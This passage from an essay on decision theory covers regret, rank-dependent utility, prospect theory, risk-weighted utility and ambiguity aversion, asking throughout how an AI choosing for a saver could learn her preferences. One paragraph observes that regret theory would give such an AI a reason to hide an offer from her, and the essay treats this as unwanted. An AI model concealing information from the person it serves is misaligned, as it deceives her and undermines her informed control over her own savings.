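In a simple version, she subtracts from each result's utility any amount by which it falls short of the option's expected utility. With the original utilities of 0, 1 and 2, A cannot disappoint her and is worth 1. B has an expected utility of 1.09, so winning nothing falls short by 1.09 and winning a million falls short by 0.09. The average shortfall is 0.091, which reduces B's value to 0.999. The same calculation gives about 0.012 for C and 0.020 for D. She therefore chooses A over B and D over C, and no number in the calculation is close to 9.

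The explanation is odd, because nearly nine tenths of B's penalty comes from the 89 tickets on which she wins a million and feels slightly let down, which is hardly what a cautious person fears about B. It also works only if each unit of shortfall lowers her utility by between about 0.99 and 1.10 units, since she switches to B below that range and to C above it. Baccelli and Mongin claim that a very prudent person, who judges each option by its worst result after disappointment, would choose A and D. But on their own figures she would choose C instead of D, because C's average payout is lower, so getting nothing from it is less disappointing.

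Disappointment makes the value of a ticket depend on what other tickets would have paid, so it violates the sure-thing principle if the outcomes are sums of money. A defender of the principle can answer that winning nothing is two different outcomes, "nothing, far below what I expected" and "nothing, much as I expected". Disappointment then no longer violates the principle, but only because outcomes that were the same sum of money now count as different.

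### When one nothing differs from another

This way of saving the principle worried decision theorists early on. Howard Raiffa complained that "no longer is zero the same as zero", and Tversky warned that without limits on redescription the theory becomes empty. Suppose a man picks coffee over tea, tea over juice, and juice over coffee. We can make his choices consistent by treating "coffee instead of tea" and "coffee instead of juice" as different drinks, but then any choice he made would count as maximizing utility.

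John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A difference in regret seems to meet this condition, because it is reasonable to want to avoid a painful thought, but a difference in the number printed on a losing ticket does not. The man with the drinks would have to explain why coffee is worse when the alternative is juice before he could count it as a different outcome.

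The philosopher James Dreier objected that a good reason for somebody's choices may not be *her* reason. She may have taken A and D because she misread the odds, in which case regret would excuse her choices without explaining them. Baccelli and Mongin therefore favour a rival principle, which treats outcomes as different only when the person actually prefers one to the other. They doubt that an interview could establish such a preference. She may say that she would have regretted B, but that doesn't show that she treats winning nothing with regret and winning nothing without it as separate outcomes, or how much worse the first is.

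*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends a more permissive position. Standard decision theory assumes that the description of a problem already contains everything relevant to the person, so it offers no way to judge whether the description is legitimate. That seems right, and it means that limits on what a description may include have to come from psychology or ethics.

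The view is also less at risk of being empty once d has a fixed value. If d is 10, then whenever she could have a sure million instead, she must turn down any gamble between 5 million and nothing with less than an 11 in 12 chance of winning. An AI can check whether her choices fit this.

### Utility over what would have happened

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) make redescription precise in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. Each of their outcomes lists the option chosen, its result, and the result every other option would have had. They impose von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms on lotteries over these longer outcomes. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms has a cardinal utility function on those outcomes.

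They use the common ratio choices to show what happens to independence. With money as the only outcome, each option in the lower pair mixes the option above it with the same "nothing", so independence requires the same choice in both pairs. On the larger domain, one mixture includes "I chose the 4,000-dollar gamble, got nothing, and would have got nothing anyway", and the other includes "I chose the 3,000-dollar gamble, got nothing, and would have got nothing anyway". Because these added outcomes differ, independence no longer requires her to make the same choice in both pairs.

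Her two choices therefore do not violate the axiom, because it does not apply to them. Baccelli and Mongin consider this kind of defence trivial. They would want the axiom, applied to the new outcomes, to *imply* that someone who takes A should take D. Koch and colleagues show the weaker result that her choices can be coherent.

Their numerical example again raises the question of how large the regrets must be. They use a regret formula of Bell's with a parameter of 0.003, which gives the common ratio pattern when the draws are separate. But at that setting, getting nothing when the other option would have paid $3,000 is as bad as losing about $8,100, and missing out on $4,000 is as bad as losing about $163,000. A parameter of about 0.0023 would still give the pattern and would reduce these losses to roughly $1,000 and $10,500.

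The larger domain also removes cycles. Suppose one lottery pays 2, 4 or 9, a second pays 1, 6 or 8, and a third pays 3, 5 or 7, with each lottery drawn separately and its three sums equally likely. Someone who only wants to win more than the alternative would have paid will choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, because each choice gives her a five-in-nine chance of winning more. Her choices among sums of money form a cycle, but "the first instead of the second" and "the first instead of the third" are different outcomes on the larger domain, so her preferences there are transitive.

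In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) also let the value of what happens depend on what could have happened, but they conclude that rationality does not require expected utility. In one of their examples, a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who have equal claims to it. Many people would rather toss a coin than simply give the kidney to either patient. No utilities for "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it" can represent this preference, because the expected utility of the toss is the average of the two, which is never greater than both. The preference makes sense if Bob's getting the kidney is better when Ann would have got it had the coin landed the other way.

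Koch and colleagues would keep the axioms and add Ann's lost chance to the outcome. Bradley and Stefánsson reject ethical actualism, their name for the assumption that only what actually happens matters. The two proposals differ little in practice for someone choosing on another person's behalf, because both require knowing how much that person cares about what might have been.

### Whose regret, when an AI chooses?

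An AI that accepted this view would maximize a utility that depends on what the woman gets and on what the AI turned down to get it. Her own choices may be a poor guide to that utility. They show how bad it is for her to get nothing after she herself has refused a million, but when the AI chooses, she has refused nothing. She might blame herself less, or she might be furious with the AI, so the value of d that explains her past choices could be too high or too low for choices the AI makes for her.

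The right choice also depends on what she finds out. If d measures only a feeling, and she never learns that a sure million was on offer, then d is zero and the AI should take B, which is worth 1.09 against 1 for A. If she has a probability p of finding out, the sure million is better only when p × d exceeds 9. With d at 12, the AI should take the million if the chance that she finds out is above three quarters. To prevent the feeling, the AI would have to hide the offer itself, because A pays a million on every ticket and she would know what she had missed even without knowing which ticket won.

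This gives the AI a reason to hide information from her, which few people would want from someone managing their savings. But she may care about the loss itself as well as how it feels. The coin toss is fairer to Ann even if nobody tells her about it, and the woman may similarly think it worse to have lost a sure million whether or not she knows. She may also object to the concealment, and by Broome's principle her objection belongs in the outcome too. The AI has to ask her about both.

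An AI choosing for such a person cannot rely on regret theory to work out how much bolder to be when she won't learn how the rejected option turned out. Somasundaram and Diecidue (2017), in *Regret theory and risk attitudes*, tested how feedback about the rejected option affects choices. Regret aversion predominated, but participants did not show the pattern the theory predicts, of seeking risk when a gain is unlikely and avoiding it when a gain is likely.

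Watching her choose also has limits. Koch and colleagues prove that choices within a single situation reveal only how much better one option is than another, given what each would have paid. If she takes A, the AI cannot tell whether she dreads the regret that B might bring or looks forward to the relief of having played safe. It can choose between A and B for her without knowing this, but not decide whether to bring her such a choice at all. For that, it would have to ask which situations she would rather be in.

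## Theories that keep utility and weight probabilities differently

Theories of regret and disappointment explain the woman's caution by including those feelings in the outcomes. Her caution may instead come from how she combines outcomes with their probabilities. She would then have an outcome utility u that gives each sum of money a definite value, but she wouldn't rank lotteries by the expected value of u. An AI that learned u exactly could still choose badly for her if it maximized that expected value.

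Suppose, as before, that u(nothing) = 0, u(1M) = 1 and u(5M) = 2. Suppose also that she gives a probability p the weight w(p) = p² when she chooses, where w is her probability weighting function. Certainty then has a weight of 1, an even chance 0.25 and a 10 percent chance 0.01. The hard part is deciding which probabilities to put into w.

### Why weighting each outcome separately fails

The obvious method, multiplying each outcome's utility by the weight of its probability and adding up the results, can lead her to choose a dominated option. Suppose she can choose between a sure million and a coin toss that pays 1 million on heads and 5 million on tails. Each result of the toss has a weight of 0.25, so the toss is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.75, while the sure million is worth 1. She would turn down the toss, although it never pays less than the sure million and sometimes pays more. This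 happens because the two weights for the toss add up to only a half.

A function that exaggerates small chances fails in the opposite direction. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) estimates that a typical person gives a 10 percent chance of a gain a weight of about 0.186 and a 1 percent chance a weight of about 0.055. Replacing a 10 percent chance of 100 dollars with ten separate 1 percent chances of 90, 91 and so on up to 99 dollars therefore raises the total weight on winning from 0.186 to 0.55. Weighting each chance separately favours the new lottery, although every prize in it is smaller.

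Wakker and Deneffe credit Peter Fishburn with discovering this fault in 1978. The original version of prospect theory avoided it by assuming that people discard obviously dominated options before they value the rest, which some critics thought too convenient. Rescaling the weights to add up to one does not remove the fault either. With w(p) = p², an even chance of a million or nothing has rescaled weights of a half each and is worth 0.5. If half of the winning tickets pay a dollar more, the combined rescaled weight on winning drops to a third, and the improved lottery is worth only about 0.33.

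### Ranking the outcomes first

Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*, introduced a different approach, now called rank-dependent utility. It applies w to the chance of doing *at least* as well as a given outcome, so the outcomes must first be ranked.

With two outcomes, she starts from the worse one, which she is sure to get or beat. She then adds the possible improvement, weighted by w of its probability p:

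u(worse) + w(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

The coin toss between 1 million and 5 million is now worth 1 + 0.25 × (2 − 1) = 1.25, so she chooses it over the sure million.

With more outcomes, she repeats the step all the way up the ranking. If x₁ is the worst outcome and xₙ the best, the lottery is worth

u(x₁) + w(chance of x₂ or better) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + w(chance of xₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

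If w(p) = p, this is expected utility. In general, the weight on an outcome is w(chance of doing at least this well) minus w(chance of doing better). These weights add up to one because everything in the sum cancels except w(1), which is one. The theory also respects dominance. Improving a prize, or moving probability from a worse prize to a better one, raises her chance of reaching some levels of utility without lowering her chance of reaching any other. Since w never falls as the chance rises, the value of the lottery cannot fall.

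Quiggin also gave axioms for the theory, but other theorists questioned the mathematics. *The axiomatic basis of anticipated utility* (1994) showed that a minor change to the axioms was enough to fix the problem.

Allais's options now come out as follows:

| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1 million for certain | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| B: 89% chance of 1 million, 10% chance of 5 million | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (2 − 1) | 0.9901 |
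| C: 11% chance of 1 million | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| D: 10% chance of 5 million | 0.10² × 2 | 0.0200 |

She takes A and D. In both problems, the riskier option offers a 10 percent chance of 4 million more, which adds 0.01 to its value, but lowers her chance of winning anything by one percentage point. A drop from 100 to 99 percent subtracts 1 − 0.9801, or 0.0199, while a drop from 11 to 10 percent subtracts only 0.0021. With this w, she takes A and D for any value of u(5M) between 1.21 and 2.99. Under expected utility, both drops subtract 0.01, so no value of u(5M) produces both choices.

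An AI that maximized the expected value of the same u would choose B for her, because B's expected utility is 1.09 and A's is 1. It would be right about how much she values every sum of money, and it would give up her certain million against her wish. In the second problem it would choose D, as she does, so anyone testing it only on long shots would notice nothing wrong. (Someone who thinks her weighting is a mistake would say that the AI has done her a favour.)

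Rank-dependent utility, unlike regret theory, also produces the pattern when the tickets are arranged as Savage arranged them, because it depends only on the chances within each option. Tversky and Kahneman tested such an arrangement on 156 money managers, using payoffs that depended on the change in the Dow Jones index's closing value from one day to the next. In the first problem, the managers could take 25,000 dollars for certain or a gamble that paid 25,000 if the change was below 30, nothing if it was from 30 to 35, and 75,000 if it was above 35. In the second problem, both options paid nothing if the change was below 30, and the other payoffs stayed the same. In the first problem 68 percent took the certain sum, in the second 77 percent took the option that could pay 75,000, and 53 percent did both. Tversky and Kahneman counted this against regret theory.

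Squaring the probabilities does not, however, explain the common ratio effect in the woman's choices about her savings. Dividing both chances of winning by four divides their squares by sixteen, so her preference cannot change if w(p) = p². To represent those choices, the AI needs a weighting function with a different shape.

### Gains, losses and a starting point

Tversky and Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory (1992) ranks outcomes as Quiggin's theory does, but treats them as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now, instead of as levels of wealth. Gains and losses have separate weighting functions. A gain's weight comes from the chance of doing at least as well as that outcome, and a loss's weight comes from the chance of doing at least as badly. The value of a lottery is the weighted utility of its gains plus the (negative) weighted utility of its losses.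 If a lottery has both gains and losses, its weights need not add up to one.

Their formula for utility is

u(x) = x^α for a gain of x, and u(−x) = −λx^α for a loss of the same size,

and their formula for the weights is

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

They estimated the parameters from the choices of 25 graduate students, who compared gambles with sure sums in three one-hour sessions. The median α was 0.88, so utility flattens slightly as a gain or loss grows. The median λ, which measures loss aversion, was 2.25, and the median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A curve with these γ values is steep near 0 and 1 and fairly flat in between, so it gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

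The students' answers show the effect directly. These are the sure amounts that the median student considered equivalent to each gamble:

| Gamble | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Win 100 dollars | gain of 14 | gain of 78 |
| Lose 100 dollars | loss of 8 | loss of 84 |

People seek risk when a gain is unlikely, which helps explain why they buy lottery tickets, and avoid risk when a gain is likely. They do the opposite with losses. They would pay more than the expected loss to remove a small chance of losing, as buyers of insurance do, but would gamble to escape a nearly certain loss.

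With these parameters, the theory reproduces the woman's choices about her savings. If the utility of 3,000 dollars is 1, the 80 percent chance of 4,000 is worth about 0.78, so she takes the certain sum. In the lower pair, the 20 percent chance of 4,000 is worth 0.34 and the 25 percent chance of 3,000 is worth 0.29, so she takes the chance of the larger prize. But the same parameters fail on Allais's gambles over millions. They make the utility of 5 million about 4.1 times that of 1 million, so she would take B. With these weights, she would choose A only if the ratio were below 1.47. The utility curve comes from the students' choices between gambles involving hundreds of dollars, so an AI that applied it to millions would be extrapolating a long way.

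The reference point is a harder problem for the AI. Suppose the woman's savings stand at 100,000 dollars, down from 110,000 a year ago, and the AI can either add 5,000 for certain or take an even chance of adding 10,000 or nothing. Measured from today's balance, both options are gains. By the published parameters, the gamble is worth 0.77 times as much as the certain 5,000, so she wants the certain sum. Measured from last year's balance, the certain option is a loss of 5,000, and the gamble is an even chance of losing 10,000 or nothing. By the same parameters, the gamble is 0.84 times as bad as the certain loss, so she wants to gamble, even though each option leads to the same final wealth as before.

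A cardinal u for gains and losses doesn't determine a choice until somebody fixes its zero, the reference point, and Tversky and Kahneman admit that no formal theory explains how people settle on one. The AI would have to choose among today's balance, last year's, the amount she paid in, and the amount she needs to retire. It can ask her, but its own account statements may already have influenced her answer, since a screen that shows the fall from 110,000 can lead her to think of recovering a loss.

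Tversky and Kahneman proposed the theory as a description of how people choose, not a recommendation. They wrote that people's choices are "orderly, although not always rational in the traditional sense". So an argument that the AI should respect the woman's weights has to come from elsewhere.

### Beliefs, desires and attitude to risk

In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Buchak (2017) summarizes the best-known argument of this kind. She defends risk-weighted expected utility, which has the same formula as Quiggin's theory but uses the person's own probabilities when none are stated. Buchak calls the weighting function a risk function and holds that each person may choose her own risk function, just as she may choose her own ends.

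In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak compares two people who would both rather have 50 dollars than a coin toss that pays 100 dollars or nothing. Alice needs exactly 50 dollars for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second 50 dollars as much as the first, but he wants to be sure of getting something. Expected utility has to explain both preferences by saying that the second 50 dollars adds less utility than the first, which is true of Alice but false of Bob. On Buchak's theory, Bob's utility can be the number of dollars. If his weighting function is p², the coin toss is worth 25 dollars to him.

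The wrong explanation also leads to wrong predictions. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if someone who maximizes expected utility would refuse an even chance of losing 100 dollars or winning 110 at every level of wealth, she must also refuse an even chance of losing 1,000 dollars or winning *any* amount, which hardly anybody would do. Bob refuses the small bet too, since to him it is worth −100 + 0.25 × 210, or −47.50 dollars. But he will risk losing 1,000 dollars on a coin toss if he stands to win more than 3,000.

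In Buchak's positive argument, a person reasoning from ends to means needs to know how much she values each outcome and how likely each option is to produce it. She must also decide how far to protect herself against the worst results at the expense of the best ones, which her utilities and probabilities don't determine. Expected utility theory requires everyone to make this trade-off in the same way, with w(p) = p. Buchak thinks this requirement needs a defence, because two people with the same values and beliefs could reasonably adopt different strategies for getting what they want.

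*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates the point with two people who use AI assistants to book dinner. Nate and Kate both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, and both think they have a 50 percent chance of getting a table there. Nate tries for the fashionable restaurant, and Kate books the mediocre one. An assistant given only their utilities and probabilities would treat them alike.

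Buchak distinguishes caution from pessimism, which is thinking bad results more likely than they are. The Allais tickets show the difference. In option B, the losing ticket has a weight of 0.0199, while the ten tickets that pay 5 million share a weight of 0.01, so the losing ticket counts about twenty times as much as each of them. But if the woman could put a prize on any single ticket, with nothing on the others, she would not mind which one. She thinks all the tickets equally likely, and the losing ticket counts for more in B only because it has the worst result.

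It is more doubtful that her attitude to risk is separate from her *desires*. Bradley and Stefánsson's kidney example suggests that people can care about how chances are distributed as well as about who gets what. If the woman cares about safety in that way, safety could count as one more thing she wants. Risk-weighted utility gives B a value of 0.9901, and so does ordinary expected utility if getting nothing after refusing a sure million has a utility of −9.99. An AI that saw her choose only between A and B could not tell whether a function w or strong regret explained her choice. More choices would help, because w affects every gamble, whereas the regret arises only when she could have had a sure million. Buchak argues at length that risk-weighted utility theory is not expected utility with more complicated outcomes.

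Another objection accepts the distinction but finds fault with the result. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), a post on a philosophy blog, argues that a person who violates expected utility has preferences that don't match her own estimates of how valuable the options are. B's utility will turn out to be 0, 1 or 2, and if she had to estimate it in advance, a natural answer would be 1.09, which has the smallest expected squared error. She would then be turning down an option that she estimates to be better than a sure million. This is uncomfortable, but it seems to me that the argument assumes part of what it needs to prove. The *expected* error is an average over the tickets, weighted by probability, and Buchak's central claim is that the person may weight them differently.

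The theory also has trouble when a coin toss decides between two options she likes equally. Let S be a sure sum with a utility of 0.25. With w(p) = p², she likes S exactly as much as an even chance of a million. If a fair coin decides which of the two she gets, she has a 75 percent chance of getting at least S and a 25 percent chance of the million. This is worth 0.75² × 0.25 + 0.25² × 0.75, or about 0.19, which is less than the 0.25 that each option is worth, so she would pay to avoid the toss. Buchak can answer that the toss creates a different gamble, with a spread of results that she dislikes. Still, it is odd for someone who doesn't care which of two options she gets to mind letting a coin decide. A similar problem arises when she makes several choices in a row, where it may cost her money.

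### Finding u without knowing w

If u and w are separate, an AI needs a way to measure one without already knowing the other. Wakker and Deneffe's method does this. By the woman's earlier answers, raising the prize on heads from 100 dollars to 130, or from 130 to 165, makes up for losing 20 dollars on tails. Let s be the weight she gives to heads when heads has the better result. Under rank-dependent utility her answers mean

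s × u(130) + (1 − s) × u(0) = s × u(100) + (1 − s) × u(20)

s × u(165) + (1 − s) × u(0) = s × u(130) + (1 − s) × u(20).

Rearranging both gives

s × [u(130) − u(100)] = (1 − s) × [u(20) − u(0)] = s × [u(165) − u(130)],

and dividing by s leaves u(130) − u(100) = u(165) − u(130). The weight s has dropped out, so heads can even be an event whose probability nobody knows, such as a candidate's winning an election.

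The method works only if heads has the better result in every gamble. If tails paid more in one of them, the weight on heads would be different in that gamble and would not cancel. For the same reason, under prospect theory the prizes she names must all be gains or all be losses.

Once the AI has u, it can find w by asking a few more questions. It could ask what chance of winning 5 million, and otherwise nothing, she would find as good as a sure million. If she maximized expected utility, she would say 50 percent, because u(5M) is twice u(1M). If her w(p) is p², she would say about 71 percent, because 0.71² is about 0.5. From that answer the AI learns that w(0.71) is about 0.5.

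Wakker and Deneffe tried the method with imaginary sums of money and imaginary years of life, and found much the same utility curve for both. They then asked people what chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, would be just as good as the outcome a quarter of the way up each utility scale. Under expected utility the answer should be 25 percent. The average answer was 36 percent for money and 54 percent for years of life. So people seemed much more cautious about their lives than about their money. This difference, without a matching one in utility, is what one would expect if attitude to risk is something in addition to utility. But Wakker and Deneffe point out that some of the excess over 25 percent may have another cause, since people asked to name a probability may pay too much attention to probabilities.

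### How much the choices determine

Buchak's representation theorem gives conditions under which such a separation is possible in principle. If a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, which are weaker than those of expected utility, then she maximizes risk-weighted expected utility for exactly one probability function and one risk function, and her u is cardinal. A woman who takes A and D has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, but it can still be true that she values the step from 1 million to 5 million as much as the first million.

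Buchak's theory replaces independence with an axiom about trade-offs. Suppose a person would accept 20 dollars less on tails in return for 10 dollars more on heads when heads has the worse result. Expected utility requires her to accept the same exchange when heads has the better result, if her other choices show that 10 dollars is worth as much to her at the higher level. Buchak's axiom doesn't require this, because it lets the AI infer equal steps in utility from equal trade-offs only when the gambles rank the events in the same order. Someone whose utility is just the number of dollars, and who gives the better side of a coin a weight of one third, will accept the first exchange and refuse the second. This pattern resembles the view that we may take 20 dollars from a rich person to give 10 to a poor one, but not the reverse.

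This uniqueness of u depends on the assumption that she ranks lotteries by the rank-dependent formula, and other formulas also allow A and D.

Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, adds a single number, β, to expected utility. An outcome is disappointing if it is worse than the lottery's certainty equivalent, and disappointing outcomes count 1 + β times as much as the others in the average. Allais behaviour requires a positive β, and how large it must be depends on u. When B is worth less than a sure million, winning nothing is its only disappointing outcome, and B's value is 1.09/(1 + 0.01β). She therefore takes A only if β is above 9, the same threshold that regret over a lost million had to exceed.

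Chew Soo Hong's weighted utility gives extra weight to particular outcomes, whatever their rank. If winning nothing counts eleven times as much as winning either prize, B is worth 1.09/1.10, or 0.991, and she takes A and D. Chew and Epstein (1989) place this theory in a family that overlaps the rank-dependent family only in expected utility. The u in weighted utility is not cardinal. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 with weights of 11, 1 and 1 rank every lottery over Allais's three outcomes exactly as utilities of 0, 1/2 and 2/3 do with weights of 11, 2 and 3. The step from 1 million to 5 million is as large as the step from nothing to 1 million in the first version, but a third as large in the second. The AI could not learn which version is right from any choice between these lotteries.

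Mark Machina's theory of 1982 drops the single u and assumes only that her preferences change smoothly as the probabilities change. She then ranks small changes to any given lottery by the expected value of a "local" utility function, which may differ from one lottery to the next. For the woman with w(p) = p², moving a little probability from 1 million to 5 million is worth as much as moving it from nothing to 1 million if she holds D, but only about a tenth as much if she holds B. An AI could use the local function to make small adjustments to her savings, but it would need a new function after every large change.

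Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, suggest that she takes the probabilities at face value but is unsure of her utilities. She has a set of utility functions, works out a lottery's certainty equivalent under each, and goes by the lowest. For example, she might think an even chance of 10,000 dollars could plausibly be worth anything from 3,500 to 4,500, and so pay no more than 3,500. A sure sum is worth the same under every function, so caution never lowers its value. Two functions are enough to explain her choices about her savings. In their example, the 80 percent chance of 4,000 has a certainty equivalent of 2,904 dollars under the less favourable function, so she takes the sure 3,000. In the lower pair, the other function gives the lower figures, 535 dollars for the chance of 4,000 and 530 for the chance of 3,000,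 so she takes the chance of 4,000.

| Theory | What she maximizes | Does she have one cardinal u? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | the expected value of u | yes |
| Rank-dependent and risk-weighted utility | steps in u, weighted by w of the chance of reaching them | yes |
| Cumulative prospect theory | the same, separately for gains and losses | yes, once the reference point is fixed |
| Disappointment aversion | an average of u in which disappointing outcomes count extra | yes |
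| Weighted utility | an average of u in which each outcome has its own weight | no, because different pairs of u and weights fit equally well |
| Local utilities | a smooth function of the whole lottery | no, she has one near each lottery |
| Cautious expected utility | the lowest certainty equivalent over a set of utilities | no, she has a set |

All of these theories except expected utility allow A and D, so the AI needs other questions to tell those theories apart. One is whether she minds letting a coin flip decide between a sure sum and a gamble she likes equally well. If her weighting function is w(p) = p², she does. Disappointment aversion, weighted utility and cautious expected utility all imply that she doesn't care. The people in the experiment by McGranaghan and colleagues tended to *like* mixtures of a sure sum and a gamble, which most of the leading theories do not predict.

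## Ambiguity aversion and the lack of a single probability

Rank-dependent utility and its rivals explain choices between lotteries whose odds the woman knows. Ellsberg's urn raises a different problem. Someone who prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow", may obey expected utility whenever she knows the odds, but she has no probability for black.

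In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a framework that separates the two cases. An act in their framework assigns a lottery with stated odds to each state of the world, as if the winner of a horse race determined which roulette wheel she spins. She can then satisfy independence when she chooses between wheels but violate it when she bets on horses. The AI can learn a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from her choices between wheels, just as it learned her utility for Bangkok. But it cannot calculate the expected utility of a bet on black, because it has no single probability for black.

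### Valuing a bet with unknown odds

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility in 1989. The woman has a set C of probability distributions that she takes seriously, and she values each act by the distribution that is worst for it. If f(s) is what act f gives her in state s, its value is

V(f) = the minimum, over all p in C, of p(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + p(s₂)u(f(s₂)) + …

Suppose she takes seriously every urn that Ellsberg's description allows. Red then has a probability of 1/3, and black can have any probability from 0 to 2/3. With u(100 dollars) = 1 and u(nothing) = 0, the four bets are worth the following:

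| Bet | Worst urn for this bet | Chance of winning with that urn |
|---|---|---|
| Red | all equally bad | 1/3 |
| Black | no black balls | 0 |
| Red or yellow | no yellow balls | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | all equally bad | 2/3 |

Like most people, she bets on red in the first choice and on "black or yellow" in the second, because she judges each bet by its worst case. For the bet on black, that is an urn with sixty yellow balls, and for the bet on "red or yellow", an urn with no yellow balls. She makes the same choices with less extreme urns in mind. If she is confident that black has a probability between 0.25 and 0.42, the bet on red is worth 0.33 and the bet on black 0.25, while "black or yellow" is worth 0.67 and "red or yellow" 0.58.

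Schmeidler's Choquet expected utility, also from 1989, replaces the set with a single measure ν of how much weight each event gets. Unlike probabilities, these weights need not add up. The formula is Quiggin's, with the weight of an event in place of the weighted probability:

u(x₁) + ν(x₂ or better) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + ν(xₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

She might give black and yellow a weight of 0.25 each, but "black or yellow" a weight of 0.67. The four bets then have the same values as they did with the narrower maxmin set. The two theories always agree when ν is convex, which means that ν(A or B) + ν(A and B) is never less than ν(A) + ν(B). Choquet expected utility also allows a preference for ambiguity. If black and yellow each had a weight of 0.4, she would rather bet on black than on red.

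In the smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, she has a probability μ(π) for each possible urn π. She works out a bet's expected utility for each urn, applies a function φ to the result, and averages:

V(f) = the sum, over all π, of μ(π) × φ(expected utility of f with urn π).

If φ is a straight line, this is expected utility with the average probability. If φ flattens as it rises, she dislikes bets whose chance of winning depends on which urn she has. Suppose she thinks the urn is equally likely to hold no black balls or sixty, and φ is the square root. The bet on black then scores ½√0 + ½√0.67 ≈ 0.41, so it is as good to her as a known chance of 0.41², or about 17 percent. "Red or yellow" is as good as a known chance of 62 percent. She again chooses red over black, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow".

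The smooth model would be easier for an AI to use when it has new information about the urn. The AI would replace her μ, which represents what she believes, without changing her φ, which represents how much she minds not knowing. In maxmin expected utility, the set C can reflect both, so a narrow set might belong to someone who is well informed or to someone who worries little about not knowing.

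### How common the aversion is

Estimates of how many people are averse to ambiguity differ widely. Charness, Karni and Levin (2013), in *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, found that a large majority of their subjects were neutral to ambiguity, many gave incoherent answers, and few were averse or seeking. Zimpelmann and colleagues sorted people into four groups, each with 20 to 30 percent of the sample. One group came close to expected utility, one was averse to ambiguity, and one sought it. People in the fourth group made such large errors that their attitudes were hard to determine.

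Ambiguity aversion also weakens or reverses when winning is unlikely. Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti, in *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, note that people often seek ambiguity about improbable events because they distinguish poorly between likelihoods they are unsure of. Someone who avoids an urn whose mix of colours is unknown when the odds are roughly even may prefer an unknown small chance to a known one. An AI that learned her attitude from even bets could therefore choose the known small chance when she would prefer the unknown one.

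Some people avoid unknown odds even when those odds are certain to be better than the known ones. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and a person wins if two balls drawn with replacement have the same colour. If the share of red is p, her chance of winning is p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half. Maxmin and the smooth model both imply that she should prefer this bet to a known 49 percent chance of winning. Jabarian (2022) used a two-ball experiment to show that people may choose the known lottery anyway. It is hard to see what an AI would respect by copying that choice.

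### Is it a mistake about two-stage lotteries?

Someone could treat Ellsberg's urn as a two-stage lottery, in which chance first selects the urn's contents and then the ball. A person who multiplied out the probabilities would have no reason to prefer red to black, so perhaps people are ambiguity averse because they fail to do that arithmetic.

Halevy (2007) tested this in *Ellsberg Revisited* with four urns of ten balls each. The first held five red and five black balls, and the second an unknown mix. For the third, a draw from eleven tickets determined the number of red balls, from 0 to 10. The fourth was all red or all black, with equal probability. Subjects picked a colour to bet on in each urn and stated the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. With a prize of 20 Canadian dollars, the average prices for the four urns, in order, were 8.37, 6.66, 7.25 and 7.74 dollars. On average,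 subjects asked about a fifth less for the bet on the unknown mix than for the bet on the first urn. They also asked less for the third and fourth urns than for the first, even though the chance of winning is exactly one half in all three.

| | Same price for urns 1, 3 and 4 | Different prices |
|---|---|---|
| Same price for known and unknown urns | 22 | 6 |
| Different prices for known and unknown urns | 1 | 113 |

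These figures, which cover all 142 subjects, fit poorly with the picture of a woman who handles known odds perfectly and lacks only a probability. Halevy classified only one subject as fitting the maxmin theory in Anscombe and Aumann's framework. However, both tests required exactly equal prices. Anyone who set prices a little carelessly would fail both, which by itself would produce some association between the two results. Of the 22 subjects who passed both tests, 17 priced every bet at exactly half the prize. They may have calculated the average payout or picked a round number, but the association remained when Halevy left them out.

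Later experiments found a weaker link between being neutral to ambiguity and valuing two-stage lotteries correctly. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, report that most of their ambiguity-neutral subjects still misvalued these lotteries. Almost a quarter of the subjects who valued them correctly were not neutral to ambiguity, and all of these non-neutral subjects came from the more quantitatively trained part of the sample.

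Aydogan and colleagues compared 84 actuaries, who price risk professionally, recruited at an international congress in Berlin, with 125 university students. The participants valued bets on decks of red and black cards. Both groups valued a bet on a deck of unknown composition about 19 percent below a bet on an evenly mixed one. For a two-stage deck, which had an equal chance of being 25 percent or 75 percent red, the reduction was 13.6 percent among students but only 2.3 percent among actuaries. Aversion to the two-stage deck correlated with aversion to the unknown deck among students (0.48), but among actuaries the correlation was 0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero.

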